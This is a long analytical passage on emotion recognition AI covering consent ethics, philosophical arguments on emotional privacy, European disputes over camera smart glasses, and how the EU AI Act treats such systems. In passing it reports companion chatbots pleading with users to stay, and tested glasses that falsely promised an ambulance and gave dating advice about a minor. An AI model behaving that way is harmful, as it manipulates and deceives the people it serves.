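Companion apps may both help and harm lonely people more than anyone else. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which such apps relieved loneliness. But people who depend on an app for company are easier to influence when they try to leave. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues can't show what happens after months of attachment, because participants chatted with an unfamiliar chatbot for only 5 or 15 minutes, and the longer chat didn't change the results. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scammers already screen targets for loneliness, wealth and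 a lack of scepticism, and drop people who don't qualify.

Concern about young people is older than companion chatbots, which some US states now regulate. In 2017 journalists reported that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". *Online Manipulation* treats this as a case in which advertisers could reach vulnerable teenagers at those moments. Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state. The case still illustrates the danger, because an advertiser would need only a rough guess at a teenager's mood to show them a diet ad when they were likely to feel insecure. De Freitas and colleagues, Gressel and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all recruited adults, so their results don't show whether a 14-year-old would find it harder than an adult to leave a companion chatbot that begs them to stay.

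## Consent of the person being read

Suppose Ruth and Daniel meet in a bar, and Ruth wears glasses that analyse his face and voice and show her a guess at what he feels. Ruth chose the glasses and can take them off whenever she likes. Daniel is the person read, so the analysis needs his consent, which is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- It is informed if he knows what the glasses record, what the software infers, how often it is wrong and who receives the results.
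- It is specific if he agrees to this particular use. Agreeing to a photograph isn't agreeing to an estimate of his attraction to Ruth.
- It is free if he can refuse without paying an unreasonable price.
- It is revocable if he can change his mind and the analysis then stops.

(Sexual consent is a separate permission, and no agreement about glasses affects it.)

### Four versions of the date

In the first version, Ruth tells Daniel about the glasses and he agrees. This can meet all four conditions, but she could easily misinform him. For example, she might say that the glasses show whether he likes her, but no system has passed a test that would justify that claim. She would have to say that the glasses produce a guess, which is often wrong.

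If Ruth asks him across the table, refusing may make him look as if he has something to hide. A message the day before lets him decline more easily. He can withdraw his consent only in part, because even if Ruth takes off the glasses and deletes the scores, she can't forget seeing "bored" on the display ten minutes ago. His consent also doesn't cover anyone else, such as the waiter.

If a developer tells people that software is analysing them, they may behave differently. Daniel might smile more than usual, which would make his smiles less informative. This may tempt the developer to keep the analysis secret, but then the product works only as long as Daniel doesn't know about it.

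In the second version, the glasses are disclosed only in a dating app's terms. If only Ruth accepted those terms, they can't bind Daniel, who may never have installed the app. If he accepted them too, he probably tapped "agree" months before he met her, without reading the clause that covered every future date. Such consent is neither informed nor specific, and it is hardly free if refusing meant losing the whole app. Asking separately before each date would be much better, provided that people who said no could still use the rest of the app.

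In the third version, only Ruth knows about the AI, so Daniel has not consented to it. She might argue that he consented by coming to a public place and letting her look at him, but he agreed only to be seen by a person. Silence can count as agreement only when people know what they would be objecting to, and Daniel did not know about the AI.

In the fourth version, Daniel agrees to let Ruth film him telling a story, and a year later she runs the film through an emotion recognition program. He consented to the recording but not to the analysis, which may use software that didn't exist when he agreed. Ruth can also try different programs until one gives the answer she wants. Suppose Daniel isn't interested in her, and each of three programs correctly identifies 70% of uninterested people as uninterested. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would report interest is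 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

### Whether a reading can wrong someone by itself

Now suppose that Ruth uses the glasses secretly, sees the word "nervous", does nothing about it and deletes it. Daniel suffers no loss that he could ever notice. Some philosophers would still say that she has wronged him, and the most developed argument for this comes from a Leiden University dissertation. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, considers emotion recognition that works perfectly, and argues roughly as follows:

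1. People can't fully control what their faces and voices give away, but they can usually manage it, for example by staying composed or changing the subject.
2. They need this ability to decide how to present themselves, to keep their roles as colleague, parent and friend apart, and to smooth over conflicts.
3. A machine that reads feelings reliably and continuously would defeat the ability, whatever the person did with their face.
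4. Defeating it wrongs the person, unless there is a strong enough justification.

Prégent proposes a moral right to emotional privacy. The right doesn't protect people from being noticed. If Ruth sees Daniel blush, he loses some privacy in the ordinary way, but he can still laugh it off or blame the wine, and she can pretend she didn't see.

The obvious reply is that people read each other all the time. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made this reply about security cameras in 2007. He argued that if a camera above a street wrongs the people below, it must differ in some relevant way from a neighbour who watches the same street from a window, and he could find no such difference. Annabelle Lever answered that a state has coercive power that a neighbour lacks, and Benjamin Goold answered that institutions can monitor people systematically and keep the data. Ryberg was not persuaded that either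 point showed a violation of privacy. One can see why, since both points concern dangers in what a state might do with the pictures, and the neighbour has the same view of the street as the camera. In 2017 Ryberg applied the same reasoning to devices that read brain activity.

Prégent answers that people and machines read in different ways. When Ruth thinks Daniel looks upset, she draws on the situation they share, and she can ask him and change her mind. Software classifies him without any exchange with him. Ryberg could call this a mere improvement on human perception, but small improvements can add up to something new, as when mobile phones became pocket computers.

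The phone example shows that such a change can happen, but not that emotion recognition has reached that point. Prégent assumes that perfect systems have reached it "by definition", which leaves open how good an imperfect one would have to be. Existing software is far from that point. The voice model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested against speakers' own reports, for instance, could predict almost nothing about how excited they felt. A device that poor can't take away Daniel's composure. Ruth may still have wronged him by trying, much as someone who steams open a neighbour's envelope does wrong even if it is empty.

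### What differs when a machine does the reading

Ryberg's challenge is a useful test of the usual complaints about machines. If Ruth had no glasses but were extraordinarily perceptive, which complaints about the glasses could Daniel not also make about her?

Software can analyse millions of people and a perceptive woman only a few, but Daniel is on one date, so he couldn't complain about scale on his own behalf. Scale matters when a company or a government does the reading, and when people come to expect to be read everywhere. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, notes in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that people who feel watched may suppress spontaneity and conform. This can happen even if all the glasses in the room are switched off.

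He has a better complaint if the glasses keep records. Ruth's memory of his expression will fade, and her friends will treat her account of it as her opinion. A file of scores, however, can reach people he has never met, and someone can analyse the original video again with newer software. A developer could remove most of this difference by processing everything on the glasses and storing nothing.

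Secrecy matters more on a date. Daniel knows that Ruth can see his face, so he can control his expression, but he can't guard against a device he doesn't know about. This objection is to hiding the glasses, so it no longer applies once Ruth tells him about them.

Access is also unequal, because Ruth and Daniel can both read each other's faces but only Ruth gets a score. According to the EDPB, *The connected gaze*, a report it commissioned from a sociologist, found that people differ widely in how well they can use smart glasses, which creates power imbalances between wearers and the people they record. Giving Daniel a pair too would make the date fairer, but then neither of them could hide a moment of boredom to spare the other's feelings.

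The last difference is that the software's reading can seem to have an authority it hasn't earned. If a friend tells Ruth that Daniel seems bored, she will weigh that against what she knows of the friend. If her glasses display "Bored, 87%", that looks like a measurement, and Daniel may seem to be lying if he denies being bored. Unlike Prégent's main argument, this objection applies to the weak systems that exist now, and more strongly the weaker they are. Telling Daniel about the glasses wouldn't remove the problem. Only good evidence of accuracy, from tests on new people in similar situations, could justify treating the figure as more than a guess.

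### Harms from wrong readings and from right ones

A wrong reading harms Daniel by attributing to him a feeling he doesn't have. Ruth may leave early because the glasses wrongly showed that he was bored, and someone with partial facial paralysis could be misread this way on every date. Better software would reduce these harms.

Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes a case in which a surgeon arrives to operate, a system flags her as emotionally unstable, and her employer stops her from operating. She is upset because of a painful divorce and concern for one of her children, neither of which she meant to bring to work.

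In the dissertation, where she is called Marie, a screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and the hospital's software temporarily locks her authority to sign orders. Her colleagues look up in surprise. They had known her for her composure, and now they think it was a front. The system detected her distress correctly, and the harm comes from exposing it.

The message on the screen combines two claims, that Marie is distressed and that she isn't fit to operate. The second doesn't follow from the first, since many people work well on bad days, and Marie was looking forward to clearing her head. A defender could reply that patients have a great deal at stake, and that a hospital would be right to look for distress if it made surgeons more dangerous. But the hospital could test attention or hand steadiness, which matter directly to the patient, without asking about a surgeon's divorce.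 Prégent would also let the hospital check emotions confidentially, and would accept a system that revealed more only if the hospital could show that nothing else would keep patients safe.

Marie had formally agreed to be monitored as a surgeon, but sensors can't isolate the feelings that come from her job. She therefore agreed to much more than she intended, and she was also under pressure to accept her employer's rules.

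In another of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his own emotions to help him manage stress. At dinner with friends, his phone shows "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two guests see it. Prégent proposes dropping such notifications and letting Alfred look at his data privately. This remedy is sensible, but it suggests that the disclosure harmed Alfred rather than the reading. It also wouldn't help Daniel, because Ruth's private display is what exposes him.

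Accurate readings could also damage ordinary kindness. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, gives the examples of a parent who hides fear to comfort a child and a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling student. A person can apologize sincerely while still irritated, because an apology expresses a commitment to put things right. If the other person's phone displayed "irritation", the apology might fail.

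Companies that sell emotion recognition argue that more transparency would make people more honest. Ruth might well prefer to know that her story is boring. But if she asks Daniel, he can choose how to tell her, and glasses that read his emotions would not give him that choice.

### When consent isn't enough

Prégent thinks that consent can justify some uses of accurate emotion recognition but not others. It might justify a short analysis of travellers who agree to it in return for faster airport screening, because a checkpoint doesn't depend on people exchanging feelings. In friendship and teaching, which do depend on that exchange, Prégent argues that someone who agrees to continuous analysis gives up far more than one piece of information and also affects other people, so individual consent isn't enough to justify it.

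This argument seems too strict for a single evening. If Ruth and Daniel both put on the glasses for fun and take them off after an hour, they do not seem to have affected anyone else's friendships. The argument is more convincing when many people consent to being read. If 90 of every 100 people on a dating app accept emotion analysis, the other ten will start to look suspicious, and some will accept just to avoid that. Each person who agrees makes it slightly harder for the next to refuse, even though nobody has forced anyone. An app could prevent this by keeping refusals private.

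### Europe's dispute over camera glasses

Perfect emotion recognition remains hypothetical, but glasses with inconspicuous cameras are now common. Meta sold about seven million pairs in 2025, up from two million in the previous two years combined, according to *Petition in Britain demanding ban* (AFP, published by RTL Today, 2026). In the summer of 2026, footage appeared online of girls and women whom men had secretly filmed with such glasses, and the British press began calling the devices "pervert glasses". A 17-year-old told Channel 4 News in August that a man had approached her and secretly recorded their conversation. An Instagram spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the platform removes harassing content when it finds it.

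In August HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt over smart glasses against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid argues in *Big Brother is watching* that selling a working camera that looks like ordinary glasses is a crime in Germany. In November a federation of German consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. Two days later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that a ruling is due by 24 December.

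Regulators have criticised camera glasses but mostly have not banned them. In September, Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026) reported that the Dutch privacy regulator had advised hospitals, courts and religious buildings to prohibit the glasses in their house rules. In November the regulator tested six models and advised consumers not to buy any, partly for reasons other than privacy. According to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026), one model repeatedly told a tester in a simulated emergency that an ambulance was coming when it wasn't. Another gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor.

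Oslo banned the glasses in its schools. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position, while the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said she is confident in the existing rules.

### Whether recording lights work

Meta's main safeguard is a small white light on the frame that blinks while the glasses take a photo or video. Critics worry that wearers can disable it. Meta told AFP that it had taken several steps against tampering, and that companies offering to disable the lights had shut down as a result. But wearers may not need to disable the light, because KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* reports that the Dutch tests also found lights that could be hidden.

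Even a working light informs only people who understand it. In a HateAid survey that Soares describes, 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, so it would be good for a neutral body to repeat the survey. Still, the Dutch regulator also concluded that the light doesn't inform people well enough.

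*An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (Bitkom, 2026) reports that 43% of Germans would wear smart glasses themselves, but 76% don't want other people to record them with a pair, and eight in ten want a clearly visible sign that a recording is under way. Bitkom is the German digital industry association, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate public unease. These findings suggest that wearers can't assume a stranger who says nothing doesn't mind being recorded.

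The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, suggests brighter lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. These would make it easier for bystanders to notice a recording, but they wouldn't establish that bystanders consent to it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, points out that a bystander who notices must still walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete the footage. The 17-year-old would have had to confront the man who was filming her.

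### Covert recording and covert emotion analysis

The incidents and lawsuits described here concern filming, the publication of footage and its use to train AI. Many critics also fear facial recognition, which identifies people. None of this is evidence that a wearer has secretly analysed a bystander's emotions.

Anyone with a recording of a person can upload it to a model that accepts video and ask how the person seems to feel. Some products are designed to do something similar. The Nirva necklace, for example, rates the people around its wearer, though by how they affect the wearer rather than by what they feel.

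Covert analysis would also be much harder to prove than covert filming. A video looks the same whether or not someone has analysed it, so an investigator would need the app's results, its logs or the wearer's account. The activist Theresia Crone told Soares that people already face this difficulty when they try to find out whether a company has trained AI on their data. A recording light shows that the camera is on but not what happens to the pictures, and an app that analyses Daniel's voice through Ruth's earbuds needs no camera.

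### Aids for people who can't see or interpret expressions

Smart glasses also have uses that deserve protection. *Smart glasses*, a guide from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, mentions that they can make people with visual or hearing impairments more independent. Prégent accepts that emotion recognition could help some people understand others.

If Ruth were blind, glasses that told her "Daniel is smiling" would give her information that sighted people in the bar already had. Unequal access would then be an argument for the glasses. Daniel would also have little reason to object to the description, since he is showing his smile to anyone who looks, though he may reasonably care whether the glasses store his picture or send it to a company.

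An aid that describes a person's facial movements is less intrusive than one that names an emotion, such as "He's happy." It is also more accurate, because software is better at coding facial movements than at inferring feelings.

Some autistic people may see a smile clearly but want help interpreting it, which software does badly. An aid that labelled every scowl "angry" would teach its user a stereotype. If it instead reported "he's frowning, and the music just got louder", the user could ask him whether he could hear.

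A trial of such an aid should compare it with the same device without the emotion labels, because regular practice with a parent or therapist may improve social skills by itself. Researchers should check whether users understand what their conversation partners report feeling, not just whether they can name the emotions in posed photographs. They should also ask those partners whether they minded being read by the device.

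Asking for consent can compromise an autistic user's privacy if they have to disclose their diagnosis. A short explanation such as "my glasses describe people's expressions to me" would tell the other person what they need to know without revealing the diagnosis. Relatives, teachers and colleagues can agree in advance. A blind shopper can't ask everyone in a supermarket for consent, so the device should by default give only descriptions there and store nothing.

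In dementia care, the person being read is also the one who benefits. Prégent suggests that accurate systems could detect growing distress in residents who can no longer say that they are in pain or afraid, so that staff could comfort or treat them sooner. Many of these residents can't give informed consent. They may have agreed while they still could, or a representative may have to decide for them. Either way, if a resident keeps pulling off a sensor, staff should treat that as a refusal. A false alarm leads to a short, unneeded visit from a carer, but missed distress could be serious if the home has cut its regular rounds because it trusts the software.

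## What the EU AI Act bans, restricts and permits

The EU AI Act's rules on software that reads feelings from faces depend mainly on who uses it and where, and much less on how accurate it is. An employer in the EU would normally break the law by using it on Daniel. A dating company could use it legally but would have to tell him. If Ruth used it on a date through her own glasses, the Act would give her no duties.

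The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others it classes as high-risk, and requires disclosure for some. Most duties fall on either the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, or the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority.

The European Commission has published several sets of guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

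### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Each part of this definition excludes some systems.

An AI system counts as an emotion recognition system only if its purpose is to recognize emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a product's purpose as the use its provider intends for it. A general model such as Gemini can describe how someone in a video seems to feel, but this ability alone doesn't make it an emotion recognition system. A company that builds a dating app on such a model and advertises "interest scores" has given its product that purpose.

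The system must also identify or infer an emotion. It identifies an emotion if it matches a voice or face to an emotion that someone programmed in beforehand, and infers one if it works the emotion out, for example by machine learning. This requirement could exclude software that never represents an emotion. The shopping app that learned to answer slow, flat voices with soothing messages would work just as well without a "sad" label, so its developer could argue that it doesn't infer anyone's feelings. None of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition involves software like this.

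Recital 18 (recitals are the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) lists eleven emotions, including anger, embarrassment, excitement and amusement, but only as examples. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a car that warns a sleepy driver isn't recognising emotions. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture, so software meets the definition if it reports that Daniel is happy, but not if it reports only that he is smiling. This distinction is sensible because software identifies facial movements much better than it infers feelings. Glasses that only described smiles and frowns to a blind user would therefore escape the rules on emotion recognition.

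Under the AI Act, biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, give faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats, brain signals and typing rhythm as examples. Data protection law uses a narrower definition, which also requires that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act doesn't require this, so a heart-rate trace can count as biometric data even if it couldn't be used to identify the person.

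### Why written messages fall outside

The words of a message aren't biometric data, so software that infers emotions only from text is not an emotion recognition system under the Act. The definition doesn't cover an app that decides Daniel is annoyed because he wrote "fine, whatever", but it does cover one that decides this from how he pressed the keys.

One can defend the distinction on privacy grounds, because people can choose and reread their words before sending them, whereas they can't fully control what their faces and voices reveal. But the distinction fits poorly with the evidence on accuracy, since systems in some of the tests described earlier did about as well with words as with faces or voices. It also does little about manipulation, because companion apps can send departing users written pleas to stay.

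In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, the campaign group EPIC defines emotion recognition systems more broadly, including text as a possible input alongside audio and video. This definition describes the technology better, but lawmakers didn't adopt it.

An app that transcribes a phone call and analyses only the transcript is harder to classify, because it starts from a voice but draws its conclusion from words. It probably falls outside these rules, by analogy with written text, provided that it ignores the sound.

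### Whether attraction is an emotion or an intention

Attraction isn't among the eleven emotions listed in recital 18. A dating company could argue that attraction is a preference rather than an emotion or intention.

This argument will probably fail. The Commission says "emotions or intentions" should be read broadly, and that a company can't avoid the rules by changing the label, for example by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. It also treats interest as an emotion in its examples. A university may not use biometric data to infer whether its students are interested in a lecture. A student's interest in a lecture is very different from Daniel's interest in Ruth, but it would be strange to call the first an emotion and not the second.

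Researchers often define attraction as a combination of an emotion and an intention. Article 3(39) covers both, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide which one an app had detected. Companies still have to decide whether they are measuring either one, and the law firm Hogan Lovells advises care on this point.

There is more room for argument about bodily measurements and personality. An app that displayed only how closely two heartbeats matched would be reporting a physical fact. If it called the figure "chemistry", it would be inferring a feeling from that fact, and the definition would apply.

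Personality traits such as extraversion are not emotions or intentions. An app that claims to infer them from a selfie, as SciMatch does, may therefore be a biometric categorisation system, which uses biometric data to sort people into categories, rather than an emotion recognition system. The company would then have to inform the people it sorts, but the high-risk rules would apply only if the categories were sensitive, such as health or ethnic origin. As a result, an app that claims to infer lasting character from a photograph could face lighter rules than one that claims to infer a passing mood.

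### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell or use a system for this purpose.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. The ban protects employees, trainees, volunteers, the self-employed and job applicants, and it covers offices, shops, cars and video meetings. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, though this ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. An employer may not monitor the mood of a team on video calls, even to prevent conflicts. Employees may practise with emotion recognition software if the results never reach the people responsible for HR and can't affect their jobs.

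The Act draws similar distinctions in education. A university may use eye tracking to catch students looking at forbidden notes, but not to detect whether they are anxious. Someone learning Spanish at home may use an app that reads their emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it.

Both exceptions are narrow. The medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring, or software that looks for signs of burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer can't rely on it to prevent theft. It could allow an employer to monitor stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but not to reuse the data to judge that person's performance.

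In Prégent's scenario, a hospital locks a surgeon out after detecting her distress. The hospital could cite patient safety, but under the Commission's guidelines it would have to show that the system was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method, such as an attention test, would work. Showing the result to her colleagues would be even harder to justify.

The guidelines are less clear about aids for disabled people. The Commission counts systems as medical if they help autistic employees understand their colleagues' emotions, or if they help blind or deaf people. But it also limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. An autistic employee with ordinary smart glasses can't be sure which passage applies.

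### Why the ban doesn't mention intentions

Article 3(39) covers emotions and intentions, while Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission nevertheless applies the ban to both emotions and intentions.

The Commission argues that inferring something normally includes identifying it, and that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The first argument doesn't help show that the ban covers intentions, because it concerns what a system does rather than what it detects. The second is a better reason to include them. But an employer could reply that lawmakers wrote "emotions or intentions" elsewhere when they meant both, and left "intentions" out of the ban. The employer could add that the Commission itself wants courts to read the bans narrowly because they carry the highest penalties, as Conventus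 Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains.

The omission may be a drafting accident. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban wasn't in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so lawmakers added it to an existing text.

The difference could matter for software meant to detect from an employee's voice that she plans to resign. If the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's reading, the ban wouldn't cover a system that inferred only her plan, but the high-risk rules would.

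### High-risk status everywhere else

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, under point 1(c) of Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples such as a game that measures players' frustration, call-centre software that detects customers' anger, and cameras used to look for an aggressive mood at a concert. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood is also high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result, so many wellness gadgets face the high-risk rules.

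Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable training data, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. These duties could change the market considerably, but only if regulators ask what "accurate" means. The voice model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested produced ratings of how excited people were that matched observers' ratings fairly well, but hardly matched the speakers' own. That model could pass under a technical standard that accepted observers' labels as the truth, but would fail under one that required self-reports.

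The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list from these duties, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their interests, preferences or behaviour. An app that scores how much Daniel likes Ruth profiles Daniel, so it doesn't qualify.

The draft guidelines date from May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation on them ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Individual examples may change, but the main point is unlikely to. In its final guidelines on transparency, published in July, the Commission also treats every emotion recognition system as high-risk unless the Act bans it.

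### The duty to inform people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them that the system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this includes children and that the notice must come no later than the moment exposure begins. A pop-up before a game starts would be enough, but a clause in terms of use that people seldom read would not. A dating company therefore can't rely on a user having tapped "agree" months ago.

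The duty also applies when a company analyses a recording later. A company that ran year-old recordings of video calls through new software would have to inform the people in them.

However, Article 50(3) only requires the deployer to disclose that the system is running. Under this article, the deployer doesn't have to explain why it is running or how often its readings are wrong, or ask for permission. A banner reading "This call uses emotion recognition" could be enough, but Daniel would still be far from giving informed consent. Data protection law requires more. Even with a notice, an employer using a banned system would be breaking the law.

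There is an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards.

### Dates, and products already on sale

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

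| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on emotion recognition at work and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Enforcement of those bans, including fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
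| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition, originally due on 2 August 2026 |

Products already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will have to meet them only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a company lawfully sells one pair of emotion-reading glasses in November 2027, it can keep selling identical pairs for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

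This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. It may also discourage improvements, because a company that replaced a poor detector with a much better one could lose the exemption. AI companies update their products so often that many will probably lose it anyway, though they can argue about which updates are significant.

The exemption doesn't cover the bans or the duty to inform, so a dating company that launched video scoring in 2024 must already tell its users about it.

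### When manipulation becomes illegal

A system that the workplace ban doesn't reach may still be illegal because of how a company uses its readings. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI anywhere, whether or not it uses biometric data, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
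3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition excludes a great deal. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to say may well be manipulative, and this tactic did keep people talking in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. But losing a minute or two isn't significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as a user who loses sleep night after night because the chatbot keeps answering goodbyes with pleas to stay.

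Financial harm is easier to measure. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gives the example of AI-driven design tricks that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. Suppose a dating app sold Ruth a €10 coaching session by falsely telling her that Daniel was losing interest. The app would be deceiving her, but this ban might not apply. It would be much more likely to apply if the app used the same trick to sell her a contract worth thousands of euros.

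Companies could also base a defence on the word "purposefully". If software learned by trial and error that pleading keeps users online, the company could argue that nobody designed it to manipulate. That argument seems weak once the company knows what its software is doing, because the effect on behaviour counts as well as the aim.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the system must again distort behaviour materially and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban could cover an app that exploited a 14-year-old's inexperience, but probably not one that detected that a healthy, well-paid 40-year-old was heartbroken and chose that moment to sell him something. Emotion recognition is most useful to a manipulator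 for finding such passing moments of weakness. Because Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list them, regulators would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

### Inferring sexual orientation

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data: sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. The ban isn't limited to work and education, and it doesn't require proof of harm. The Commission's examples include a platform that infers users' sexual orientation from their photographs to choose which advertisements to show them.

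A company therefore couldn't sell a product based on Wang and Kosinski's model, which predicted orientation from dating photographs. The ban applies whether or not the predictions are right, and two of the Commission's examples are systems that "claim" to infer race or religion. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as those in Leuner's replication.

Even for sensitive traits, the ban doesn't cover software that infers sexual orientation from someone's clothes or social media activity, or that estimates something about a group without classifying its members.

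Attraction detectors can reveal sexual orientation, a problem the guidelines don't discuss. If a man's glasses indicate that another man is attracted to him, they also reveal something about that man's orientation. This adds little on a dating app where both men have stated whom they want to meet, but it could expose someone in an office or a bar. The developer could argue that the Act's definition requires sorting people into categories, while its product only detects a response to one person. A regulator could answer that "attracted to men" is itself a category. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the glasses save their readings, because a few dozen of them would amount to a classification.

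### Why Ruth isn't a deployer

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A date is a personal activity, so Ruth has no duty under Article 50(3) to tell Daniel about her glasses. The European Commission interprets this exclusion broadly and applies it even to someone who posts deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. If Ruth regularly earned money from videos of her dates with the readings displayed, her activity would be professional, and she would have to tell each man about the glasses.

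The exclusion has practical reasons. The Act is largely a product safety law, and checking what people do with their own gadgets would be hard without intruding on their private lives. But the Commission says Article 50(3) is meant to make people aware of systems that can intrude on their privacy, and the glasses intrude on Daniel's privacy whether or not Ruth is paid.

Daniel might argue that the maker of the glasses is the deployer, particularly if its servers analyse his face. One of the Commission's examples supports him. It describes a pop-up notice that a computer game is capturing the player's emotions, which implies that a company can be a deployer even when its customer is using the product just for fun. The maker would reply that Ruth decided whom to analyse and why. It would probably win, because the Commission's test is who decides the purposes and manner of use. The AI Act would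 then not require anyone to tell Daniel anything.

From December 2027 the maker, as a provider, will have to assess the risks of any new model, including risks to people in Daniel's position. A visible or audible signal would be one way to reduce those risks.

### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five products. "High-risk" here means high-risk as emotion recognition, with the duties that start in December 2027.

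| Product | Banned? | High-risk? | Who must inform the person read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's tool that scores enthusiasm on video | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant, since a notice wouldn't make it legal |
| Dating app that scores video calls | Not in itself | Yes | The dating company |
| Companion that infers mood from the voice | Not in itself | Yes | Probably the companion company |
| Ruth's glasses on a date | Not in itself | Yes, so the maker has duties | Probably nobody |
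| Analyser of written messages | Not in itself | No | Nobody under Article 50(3) |

The recruiter can't avoid the ban by relabelling enthusiasm as "positive attitude". Switching to transcripts would take the tool outside the ban, but it would still be regulated because the high-risk list separately covers AI systems for selecting job applicants. An applicant could still use emotion recognition at home to practise for the interview.

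The dating company chooses to score the calls, so it is a deployer as well as the provider. It must inform Ruth and Daniel before the scoring begins, most obviously with a short on-screen message before each call. It would risk breaking a ban if it also used the scores to infer users' sexual orientation or to manipulate users into serious financial losses.

A companion that only exchanges written messages isn't an emotion recognition system, however intimate the conversation. The European Commission says in its draft that companions may become high-risk if they are meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A voice companion that only turned speech into text and replied to the text would probably fall outside this category. It isn't clear whether the category includes an assistant that adapts to the user's tone without naming an emotion. In all these cases, the provider must make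 sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

The Act places the fewest duties on message analysers. RizzGPT, for example, offers to estimate "interest level" from the text of dating-app chats. The person whose messages it analyses has no right under Article 50(3) to be told. RizzGPT would become an emotion recognition system if it also inferred interest from typing rhythm or the sound of voice messages. The ban on harmful manipulation applies even if it analyses only text.

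### Is the ban too narrow or too broad?

Recital 44 justifies the workplace and education ban by citing serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. It lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings, similar to those identified in the review by Barrett and colleagues. It adds that such systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights.

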